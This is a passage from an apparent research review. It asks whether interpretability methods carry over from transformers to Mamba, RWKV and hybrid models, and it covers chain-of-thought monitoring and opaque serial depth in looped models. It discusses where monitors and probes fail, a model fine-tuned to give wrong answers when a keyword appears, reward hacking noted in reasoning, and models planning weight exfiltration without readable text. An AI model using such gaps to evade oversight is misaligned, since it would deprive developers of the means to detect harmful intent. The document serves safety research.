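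1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies the token there. The residual stream at position 2 now contains "kite" together with the information that "red" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 forms a query from the current token, "red". Its key at position 2 comes from the copied information, which is also "red". The two match, so the head puts most of its attention on position 2.
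3. The head's OV circuit copies "kite" from position 2 and raises its score as the next token.

A single attention layer could not do this, because the key at position 2 would contain only "kite". The procedure doesn't rely on which words usually follow which, and as expected, the heads worked on repeated sequences of random tokens.

In a transformer, steps 1 and 2 both need attention because nothing else moves information between positions. Step 1 is a fixed shift by one place, which any component that takes two neighbouring tokens as input could perform. Step 2 searches by content, and the match might be two tokens back or 30,000. Attention looks indispensable for this search because it keeps a separate key and value for every earlier position, which lets the model retrieve any of them exactly, however much text has come since.

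### The attention implied by a recurrence

A selective state-space model such as Mamba has no such store, only its fixed-size state $h_t$. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, write the recurrence as

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input to the recurrence at position $t$ and $y_t$ is its output. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state the model keeps, $B_t$ controls what it writes into the state, and $C_t$ controls what it reads out. The model is "selective" because it computes all three from the current input.

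The state starts at zero, so we can substitute each step into the next:

$$h_1 = B_1 x_1$$
$$h_2 = A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2$$
$$h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3$$

Continuing to position $t$ and multiplying by $C_t$ gives

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = C_t\, A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, B_j$$

Mamba's output at each position is a weighted sum of all inputs so far, with an implied weight for each pair of positions. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) uses this to extract attention matrices from Mamba. The appendix to *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) unrolls the newer Mamba-2 in the same way and maps its terms onto those of attention, with $C_t$ as the query, $B_j$ as the key and $x_j$ as the value.

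This recovers the broad picture of a head that matches positions and copies from them, but not the tables of how strongly one token attends to another. An attention score, before the softmax, depends only on the vectors at two positions. The implied weight also depends on every $A$ in between, and so on every token in between. If those factors are all 0.9, an input from 20 positions back keeps only 12% of its strength. If one of them is close to zero, everything before that point is lost to all later positions. We therefore can't make the tables without specifying the text between the two tokens.

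The recurrence is also only one part of a Mamba layer. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) adds the layer's gates and convolution to the calculation and extends it to other recurrent models, including Griffin and RWKV. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues are wary of the whole approach, because explanations based on attention weights are often unreliable even in transformers. Elhage and colleagues had given one reason for this. An induction head's attention weights show that it attends to "kite", but not that an earlier head causes it to.

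The fixed size of the state is a harder limit, and no rewriting removes it. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, studied associative recall, in which a text lists pairs of keys and values and the model must give the value that belongs to a queried key. Let the text contain $N_f$ pairs from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and let the model have an embedding of size $D$ and a state of size $N$ per channel. To succeed with high probability, it needs

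$$N D \;\ge\; c\, N_f \log V$$

for some constant $c$. Doubling the number of pairs doubles the state the model needs, while squaring the vocabulary has the same effect as doubling the pairs. They proved a similar bound for any recurrent model with a fixed state, whatever its training. Attention avoids it because its memory grows with the text. A state-space model can therefore imitate step 2 of the induction head only up to a certain amount of text, and beyond that it has to lose something.

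### Circuits in Mamba

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) was the first paper to focus on finding circuits in a Mamba model. The model had 370 million parameters and 48 layers. Each test sentence named three friends, then described two of them giving something to someone, and stopped before the recipient's name. The model correctly completed the sentence with the third friend's name about 96% of the time.

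Ensign and Garriga-Alonso located the computation with a method developed on other networks. They replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a similar sentence with different names and checked whether the answer changed. Most of the evidence pointed to layer 39 as a bottleneck. Before the recurrence, each Mamba layer applies a short convolution, which mixes each position with the few preceding it. In layer 39, the convolution moved information about each name one position forward. The researchers then averaged the layer's activations for each name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the model's preferred name as intended more than 95% of the time. They also adapted automated tools for finding circuits, and these worked too.

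The methods carried over to an architecture they weren't designed for, but the shift by one position remained unexplained until Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) provided a likely explanation in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models from scratch on associative recall, with 32 key-value pairs per text and a vocabulary of 8,192. To see how each model solved the task, they corrupted the relevant key, then restored the original activations at a single position before the second layer. The table gives the probability that their widest models assigned to the right answer.

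| Architecture | Intact text | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based (convolution and linear attention) | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet (linear attention) | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

In the attention model, restoring the activation at the value's position is enough, because information about the key has already moved there by the second layer, as in step 1 of the induction head. In Mamba, restoring the activation helps only at the query's position, so the first layer must already have completed the lookup, which at first looks like a different algorithm.

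Arora and colleagues intervened inside the layer and found that Mamba goes through the same two stages. The convolution moves the key to a nearby position, and the recurrence then retrieves the answer. Oddly, in nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task, the key moved past its own value to the next key in the list, but this still allows the lookup. Mamba failed completely without the convolution. A single attention layer can also depend on a shift. In earlier work that Arora and colleagues cite, one such layer learned induction once it had a convolution of length two.

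They also tried a task in which the distance between key and value varies, so a fixed shift isn't enough. Mamba did well on this task even without convolutions (93.4%), by learning a two-layer induction mechanism like the transformer's. Which component does which step therefore depends on the task and on the model's other components.

Koren and colleagues wrote the Mamba circuit out in full for a simplified model with no gates, no nonlinearities and no forgetting. Let $\xi_\tau$ stand for the pair of neighbouring tokens that the convolution joins at position $\tau$. The output is

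$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} G_{vv}\, \xi_\tau\, \xi_\tau^{\top} G_{kq}\, \xi_t$$

$G_{kq}$ determines which stored pair matches the query, and $G_{vv}$ determines what the model outputs from that pair. These are the QK and OV circuits without the softmax. Without forgetting, the tokens between the pair and the query no longer affect the match, so the tables apply again. Koren and colleagues predicted which blocks of the two matrices should be zero, and the weights of a trained model fitted the prediction almost exactly. Full Mamba models followed the same capacity law after the researchers adjusted a constant by hand, but they have not proved that the full model uses this circuit.

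*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than a transformer before induction emerges, so the two may differ in practice. The evidence comes from comparing states at matching positions, which is weaker than evidence from an intervention.

The agreement between architectures is impressive, but the choice of task makes agreement more likely. To look up a value by its key, a model has to connect the two and then find the key again, so there are few other ways to succeed. Deceiving a user has no such standard procedure, so these experiments don't show that two architectures would implement deception with matching circuits.

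### Head roles that fail to transfer within transformers

Circuits often don't transfer even between transformers, so a change of architecture may not be to blame when a transfer fails. Earlier researchers found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families of transformers use different circuits to complete sentences about who gave what to whom. Sun and Toneva (2026) tested this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* by scoring how hard it is to tell two models' implementations apart by their internal representations. The score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them.

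*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) found that a head's role may not even carry over from one prompt to another in the same model. Quirke studied three transformers of 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. Researchers commonly assign a role to a head based on three kinds of evidence: removing the head damages the behaviour, its activation contains readable information about the task, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. Quirke added a fourth test. If a head carries the instruction "add", then moving its activation into a prompt about subtraction should make the model add.

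One head in Qwen2.5 looked like a good candidate for carrying the operation in problems about clock times. Restoring its activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing it. When Quirke moved the head's activation from an addition problem to a subtraction problem, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But a control activation, taken from another problem with the same computation as the target, raised it by 1.338, so the head carried broad information about the prompt rather than the operation.

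None of the heads he put through the fourth test passed it cleanly, but we can't conclude that these models have no portable representation of the operation. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and it covered only heads, so the instruction could be in the MLPs or spread over many components. His positive controls also worked only in some conditions. A known task vector raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite.

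If a label such as "the addition head" doesn't hold across prompts even within one transformer, there is little reason to look for the same head, or its counterpart, in a state-space model. Failing to find one wouldn't show that the change of architecture was the cause. Any claim that a Mamba layer plays the role of some attention head should have to pass Quirke's fourth test, with his controls, in both models.

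### Models that keep some attention

Hybrids such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 fall between the two architectures. The versions of IBM's Granite 4.0 that researchers have examined go further and keep attention in only 4 of 40 layers. The old theory might still explain the most important behavior of hybrids if that behavior depends on their attention layers. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tested a strong version of this idea, that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on the attention layers.

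Newer experiments show that attention layers and linear-attention layers do different jobs when a model looks up information in its prompt. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 a dictionary of eight pairs and asked for the value of one key. Attention layers looked up the answer, but removing the earliest linear-attention layer (a term the paper also uses for Mamba-2 layers) cut accuracy to 5% or less, even with every attention layer intact. Another group of linear-attention layers, just before the attention layer that performs the lookup, built the query for that lookup. When Zeng and colleagues copied this group's output from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the first key's value in 97% to 99% of cases.

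They even replaced this group of layers in Granite, which uses Mamba-2, with the corresponding group from Qwen, which uses a different recurrence called Gated DeltaNet. Accuracy recovered to between 92% and 94% without any change to either model's weights. This is the best evidence so far that part of a circuit can survive a change of architecture. It also shows that Quirke's result does not extend to every kind of internal state. A pointer to one entry in a list seems much more portable than an instruction to perform an operation, perhaps because the receiving prompt contains the entry.

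This finding fits the theory of Elhage and colleagues, which allows one head's output to shape a later head's query, though they saw little of this in the small model they analysed. In a hybrid, recurrent layers supply the query instead. The QK and OV formulas still describe the head that uses the query, but the method of expanding a whole model into separate paths between heads no longer works when a path runs through a recurrence.

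*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) measured how much attention contributes to answering questions that need two lookups. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model has to find "Alice" before it can answer where the ball is. In all twelve models tested, both transformers and hybrids, the main step from "Alice" to "garden" took place at a layer containing attention. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of that step, although few of its layers use attention.

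The share depends on the task. It fell to 86% in Nemotron-H when the questions used objects, owners and places instead of arbitrary keys and numbers. Kale and colleagues also wrote a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the answer matching the new fact by between 1.3 and 2.7. In those models, someone who inspected only the attention heads would miss part of the retrieval. Neither a hybrid's architecture nor its training determined whether these recurrent layers contributed to retrieval, so researchers have to test each model.

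## Do findings about internal representations carry over to other architectures?

The equations for attention heads describe how a model moves information between positions. Other interpretability methods use only the vector of activations at one position after one layer. Transformers, Mamba, RWKV and the hybrids all produce such vectors, so these methods have fewer ways to fail when the architecture changes.

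### What these methods need

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To find one, they collect prompts that show a behaviour $z$ and matching prompts that do not, and record the vector $h_\ell$ in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for each. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \neg z]$$

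While the model runs, researchers add $m\,v_\ell$ to $h_\ell$. A positive multiplier $m$ should make the behaviour more likely, and a negative one less likely.

A linear probe only reads the activations $h_\ell$. Researchers fit a weight vector $w$ so that $w \cdot h_\ell$ is high when, for example, a statement is true and low when it is false.

The tuned lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. Each layer adds its output to the stream, $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$, so the final vector is $h_\ell$ plus whatever the later layers add. An older method, the logit lens, drops those later additions and applies the model's last normalization and its unembedding matrix $W_U$ straight away:

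$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

Early layers may encode their guesses differently from the last one. The tuned lens therefore applies a correction first, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer, which researchers train to bring the result close to the model's final prediction:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

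Here $F_\ell$ can be attention, an MLP or a recurrence. The lens requires residual blocks that normalize their input before processing it, which Mamba, RWKV and almost all recent transformers have. Kimi K3 keeps some attention, but its altered residual stream is not a plain sum, so the derivation would need to be amended for that model.

### Steering and probing recurrent models

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the first systematic test of these methods on recurrent networks in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* They compared Mamba 2.8b with BTLM 3b, a transformer pretrained on the same corpus, and compared RWKV-v5 7b with the transformer Llama 2 7b. All four models had been trained for chat.

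The steering test used two-way multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, myopic reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. One question was whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The largest change in a behaviour's probability was about 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and about 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). Steering hardly changed sycophancy or refusal. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more consistently across layers.

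These effects are modest, and they come from the best layer for each multiplier, so a developer who had to choose one layer in advance would usually get a smaller effect. The transformers' effects were also modest, so the comparison between Mamba and BTLM suggests that the weakness comes mostly from the method and only slightly from the change of architecture.

Recurrent models can also be steered through their recurrent state, which transformers lack. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference of averages over this state and found that adding it also changed behaviour. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the stream already alters the state. In one demonstration, they computed a state vector from the contrast between "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it just before RWKV answered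 an English request for a story about dogs. The story came out in French, although they had added the vector only once, whereas ordinary activation steering adds it at every token the model generates.

The tuned lens worked on Mamba and RWKV much as it does on transformers. Its predictions improved with depth and beat the logit lens at every layer. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens mostly returned the input token because these models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which a transformer can also do, and not because Mamba is recurrent.

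For alignment, the probing experiment matters most. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The probes still picked out the correct answers, with an AUROC above 70% in both models. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 50%. Probes trained without labels did worse in both architectures.

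An AUROC of 70% is far too low for a safety monitor. The errors also depended on a keyword that the researchers chose, and the truth might be harder to detect in a model that deceived people for its own purposes. Still, the result shows that a Mamba model can represent the right answer while giving the wrong one, and that a method developed on transformers can detect this.

These experiments show only that the methods carried over. Paulo and colleagues computed every steering vector, lens and probe separately for each model, and didn't try using a vector from Llama in RWKV. They also didn't adjust the vectors to a common length, because activations differ so much in size between models that vectors of equal length have unequal effects.

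### Matching features across architectures

To find out whether two architectures learn the same things, researchers need units they can compare. Single neurons are a poor choice because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder instead rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

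Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction. Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while penalizing the total strength of the features, so that most features have zero strength on any given token. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as a closing bracket or a mention of a city.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) made the best-controlled comparison so far in *Towards Universality*. They compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size that uses the same tokenizer and was trained on the same corpus, the Pile. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens.

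The best correlations between Mamba and Pythia features averaged 0.74. For comparison, Wang and colleagues repeated the search between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds, where the average was 0.76, and between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model, where it was 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only about 0.02 more than changing the seed did, and much of the remaining gap from a perfect correlation of 1 came from the autoencoders themselves. When Wang and colleagues compared individual neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity between Mamba and Pythia.

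Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers tended to match one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

However, the closest matches were mostly features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix, which two models that read the same tokens are almost certain to share. More complex features typically had best correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. They also matched less well between two Pythia models, which have the same architecture, so architecture isn't the main cause. Still, a feature for deception would be among the complex ones, so it may be harder to match in a new kind of model.

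### 99.98% or 5%?

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree completely about how many features the architectures share.

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report that 99.98% of the features in a middle layer of Mamba-130m align with a feature of Pythia-70m. They recorded where each feature was active in 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They then computed the Jaccard similarity of each pair of features, which is the number of tokens where both were active divided by the number where at least one was. They matched each of the 12,288 Mamba features to the most similar of 32,768 Pythia features, and counted the pair as aligned if its similarity was above 0.35.

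A similarity cut-off of 0.35 is low. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, a similarity of 0.35 means they share about 52. The best match in the study reached only 0.412, or about 58 shared tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues set the cut-off after seeing that the scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.412, and they describe their categories as a way to divide up the data, not as an absolute standard.

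The study also had no baseline for chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on a fraction $p$ of tokens have an expected similarity of about $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.005 if they are active on 1% of tokens but 0.33 if they are active on half. Since the study counted any strength above zero as active, the chance level depends heavily on how often the features fired. The larger Pythia dictionary also gave each Mamba feature more chances to match by luck, as the paper acknowledges. The paper still suggests that circuit analysis and steering should transfer with high fidelity, but overlap in active tokens is far too little evidence for that.

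The 5% figure comes from an appendix to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, which compares Mamba-130M with GPT-2 Small. It reports that only 5% of features are transferable between the architectures, without defining "transferable". The study's autoencoder is also unusual because it compresses 768 dimensions into 230, whereas Wang and colleagues expanded 768 into 24,576. Features from such a small dictionary summarize the activations and are unlikely to represent one concept each. The two models were also trained on different text, so architecture was not the only difference between them.

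| Study | Models | What counts as a match | Comparison within one architecture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mamba-130M, Pythia-160M | Correlation in strength | 0.76 (new model seed), 0.81 (new autoencoder seed) | 0.74 on average |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | Mamba-130m, Pythia-70m | Jaccard similarity above 0.35 | None | 99.98% aligned |
| *Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* | Mamba-130M, GPT-2 Small | Not defined | None | 5% transferable |

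The two headline figures conflict much less than they appear to. Nagaraj and colleagues measured when features are active. The February paper also reports high similarity in activation (0.78), but a functional similarity of only 0.23. If these numbers are right, features in the two models can be active on the same text but do different things with it, and both papers could be describing that situation.

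We can't tell from either figure what effect a change of architecture has, because neither study applied its measure to two models of the same architecture. Wang and colleagues did, so their 0.74, though less striking, is the most informative of the three figures. But none of these models has more than about 160 million parameters, and a small model may have few of the complex features that matter most for safety.

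### A dictionary for the recurrent state

All these autoencoders take as input the vectors that pass between layers. A recurrent layer also keeps a state, which in many newer models is a matrix that the layer uses when processing later tokens. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) adapted the sparse autoencoder to this state. Most of its experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose linear-attention layers use Gated DeltaNet.

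Apart from gating, each token writes a matrix $k_t v_t^{\top}$ to the state. A standard autoencoder could learn to reconstruct the state, but each of its features might mix several writes, so researchers couldn't cleanly swap one feature for one write. Young made every dictionary entry, or atom, an outer product of two vectors, like a write. This also reduced each atom from 16,384 numbers to 256.

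This allows a direct causal test. Young replaced the model's own write at one position with the best-fitting atom and let the model continue. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, the final predictions stayed closer to the original than when he simply deleted the write. The same test succeeded 88.1% of the time in Mamba-2-370M, which updates its state by a different rule. Beating deletion is a fairly weak requirement, and the atoms did not reproduce the writes exactly. At one layer, the median divergence from the original predictions was 0.40 with the best-fitting atom, 1.09 with deletion and 2.02 with a random atom.

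Young also derived how much a small added atom $v_i w_i^{\top}$ should change the score of a given token at a later position $t$:

$$\Delta \text{score} \approx G\,\langle w_i, q_t\rangle\,\langle v_i, W_U[\text{token}]\rangle$$

$G$ is the fraction that remains after the intervening forget gates. The next factor measures how strongly the later query $q_t$ reads the atom, and the last measures how much the atom points towards the token. The formula resembles the QK and OV circuits of an attention head, with forgetting added. For the atoms Young checked, it explained 98% of the variation in measured effects.

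WriteSAE doesn't work everywhere. On one layer of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, its atoms did no better than chance under the same training recipe. In Mamba-2, the replacement test worked, but the formula and the attempts to steer generated text failed. WriteSAE shows that a method can carry over to a new architecture, but Young had to redesign it around how the new layer writes to memory.

Young's results also suggest caution in interpreting the 5% figure, because a strict measure can find little overlap even between two sets of features learned from the same model. When he retrained WriteSAE on the same model from a different random seed, fewer than 1% of the atoms reappeared with nearly the same direction, although the proportions of different types of atom stayed stable.

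### Do networks converge on the same representations?

The broader idea behind all these comparisons is that different networks trained on the same world end up representing it in similar ways. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) argues that models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. Wentworth expects something related in his natural abstraction programme, but derives it from the structure of the environment.

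One way to test this is to give an image model a set of pictures and a language model their captions. For each of the $n$ items, we list its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and see how many the two lists share:

$$S = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_i |A_i \cap B_i|$$

$A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two models' lists of neighbours for item $i$. If the models were unrelated, the expected score would be $k/(n-1)$, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items. Other measures are global and compare the pattern of similarities among all items.

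*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the representations of large models can appear to converge when they have not. The similarity expected by chance in global measures grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items compared, which inflates the scores of wide models. Researchers also tend to report the best-matching pair of layers. This gives deep models more chances of a high score, because two 48-layer models have 2,304 pairs to compare and two 12-layer models have only 144.

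Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, then repeating the entire search for the best pair of layers. They counted only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. After this correction, the trend towards convergence in the global measures largely disappeared. Agreement about nearest neighbours remained, but not about the distances to them. They concluded that networks converge on local relationships rather than on one shared global structure.

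*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the global measures depend on numerical similarities. The paper introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest network of links that joins all the items in each model, then counts the links the two networks share. After the same correction for chance, this measure also showed convergence, which generally strengthened as models grew.

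You and colleagues then made both measures sensitive to distance by giving every shared link or neighbour a weight:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X(i,j) - \log D_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right)$$

$D_X(i,j)$ is the rescaled distance between items $i$ and $j$ in model $X$, and a smaller $\tau$ requires closer agreement. As $\tau$ decreased, the scores fell and the trend with model size flattened, both locally and globally. But small values of $\tau$ are very strict, since a 10% difference in distance leaves a weight of 0.91 when $\tau = 1$ but less than 0.0001 when $\tau = 0.01$. So the finding means only that larger models show much less convergence in exact distances than in which items belong together, and distances in two models could still be related.

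This is good evidence that some structure comes from the world and not from the network. It is less direct evidence about a change of architecture, because the comparisons were chosen to vary the kind of data, not to isolate the effect of replacing attention. We still depend on small studies like that of Wang and colleagues for evidence about that effect.

There is also evidence that networks can produce the same outputs through different computations. GPT-2 and Pythia, both transformers, use different circuits to complete the same kind of sentence. Barez and colleagues find more support for weak universality, in which models learn similar algorithms, than for strong universality, in which they also learn similar representations.

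### What convergence would buy

Detailed findings about one model would be much more likely to apply to the next if strong universality held. Barez and colleagues warn that if only the weak form holds, even a complete understanding of one model might not generalize to others.

The results on distances suggest that findings would carry over in part. A steering vector has a particular direction and length in one model's activation space, and even if another model places the same items near each other, that gives no reason to expect the same vector to work there. Labelled examples are more likely to remain useful. If true statements lie near one another in a transformer, convergence gives us some reason to expect the same in its replacement, and researchers could use the old examples to train a new probe. Paulo and colleagues did roughly this. Someone would still have to rerun the experiment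 on the new system.

They would also have to check that the new tool works, because these methods can fail silently. As Barez and colleagues point out, a steering vector that stops working does not raise an error. A probe would likewise keep producing scores for a new architecture even if the scores no longer meant anything.

Even if different systems converged on exactly the same concepts, they could use them for different ends. A doctor and a poisoner may have the same understanding of a lethal dose. In the formula for expected utility, $\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$, two agents can share every probability $P(o \mid a)$ and still disagree about which action to take because their utilities $U$ are opposite. The case for convergence is that networks that learn from the same world are under similar pressure to predict it. That pressure favors similar probabilities, but it doesn't determine what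 the networks will pursue.

The models that made errors for "Bob" show this on a small scale. Fine-tuning changed their answers but left information about the correct answers inside them. A researcher who compared only the information inside the models could easily have missed the change in their answers. Inspecting features one at a time may also miss it because, as Barez and colleagues note, features with harmless descriptions can still contribute to deceptive behaviour.

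A monitor can still use concepts that two systems share, even if their motives differ. A probe can catch a false answer only if the model represents the truth in a readable form, but the model's reason for giving that answer doesn't matter. Predicting when a new system will start giving false answers is harder, and depends on how training shaped its behaviour as well as on what it knows.

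## What do looped models do to safety arguments that rest on readable reasoning?

Developers can also look for bad intentions by reading a model's chain of thought. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads this text and flags anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the response or review it. Unlike circuits and probes, this method needs no access to activations, but it still depends on architecture, because the main reason to trust it is an argument about how many steps a transformer can compute before it has to write something down. In September 2026, a reported change to one OpenAI model weakened that argument, although the model was still a transformer.

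### Why a transformer has to think out loud

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organizations, sets out the argument. While a transformer computes a token, information can only move up through the layers. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, but only from lower layers. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes a token and then reads it on the next pass. Any reasoning with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore go through the text.

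A safety argument needs more than this. Its premises are:

1. Limited depth. The model can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps per token.
2. Hard harms. The most dangerous actions require more consecutive steps than that. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company. They leave open whether it is true of the most serious harms in general.
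3. Readable text. Pretraining on human writing gives the model a "natural language prior", so it uses words in its reasoning much as people do.
4. Relevant text. The part of the reasoning that reveals the danger is in the text. The architecture forces some of the reasoning into words, but the visible part could look harmless.

Only the premise of limited depth is about architecture. Whether the text is readable depends on how developers train the model, and heavy reinforcement learning could make it less readable.

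Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model that needs to think out loud and one that merely tends to. Models caught cheating on a task have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, perhaps without needing to. A monitor can use this tendency, but if the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model is safe.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He and Fan (2026) proved that some tasks do require a written chain of thought. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach on it, and count a transformer's forward pass as a shallow circuit. If the ceiling is below 100%, replacing the chain of thought with filler or a restatement of the question limits any transformer's accuracy to the ceiling, regardless of its training.

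The theorem should also cover a model that repeats its layers a fixed number of times, because that still counts as shallow. But it doesn't give the number of layers needed to plan a particular cyberattack. A looped model can stay within the theorem's limits and still do more without text than the model it replaces.

### Counting steps between words

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified the premise of limited depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computing steps that doesn't pass through anything people can read. Counting layers gives a rough value.

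In a standard transformer, each step in such a chain goes up one layer, either staying at the same position or moving to a later position through attention. With $L$ layers, the chain has at most $L$ steps, however long the text is.

A looped model runs some of its layers several times per token. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes one in which the middle layers take in both the output of the early layers and their own output from the previous round. If there are $a$ layers before the loop, $m$ layers inside it and $b$ after it, and the loop runs $r$ times, the depth is

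$$a + r\,m + b$$

A looped model that has 20 layers before the loop, 40 inside it and 20 after it, and runs the loop four times, has a depth of $20 + 4 \times 40 + 20 = 200$. That is twice the depth of an ordinary 100-layer model, although the looped model stores only 80 distinct layers. Running the loop ten times would give a depth of 440 without adding any weights.

In a nonlinear recurrent network, each position's state depends on the previous position's state, so a chain can also move sideways along the text. It can take up to $L$ steps upwards and about $T$ sideways, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Linear recurrences like Mamba's add much less depth, because a computer can combine their steps in pairs instead of one after another.

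A model with a continuous latent chain of thought departs furthest from readable reasoning. It feeds its final activations back into the first layer instead of writing a token, so each reasoning step adds a full pass through the network.

| Architecture | Longest chain without readable text, in layers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L$ | 100 |
| Looped transformer | $a + r\,m + b$ | 200 |
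| Nonlinear recurrent network | about $L + T$ | 100,100 (100 layers, 100,000 tokens) |
| Latent chain of thought | $L$ times the number of latent steps | 100,000 (100 layers, 1,000 steps) |

Layers are a crude measure of depth because they vary in complexity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the computation into simple operations with at most two inputs. Adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds, so a neuron with four inputs needs one step to multiply by the weights, two to add and one to apply the activation function, for a depth of 4. By this count, the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, has a depth of at most 11,662.

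Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with activation vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17)$$

With $d = 8{,}192$ and $S = 262{,}144$, each layer contributes $52 + 18 + 17 = 87$ steps, so the 100-layer model has a depth of 8,700. If the same count per layer applies to the looped model, its depth is 17,400, slightly more than the 17,000 that Sheffield and colleagues give as the maximum for any open model with a readable chain of thought. Doubling $d$ would add only 4 steps per layer, and doubling the text length would add 1. This is why making ordinary transformers bigger has increased their depth only slowly.

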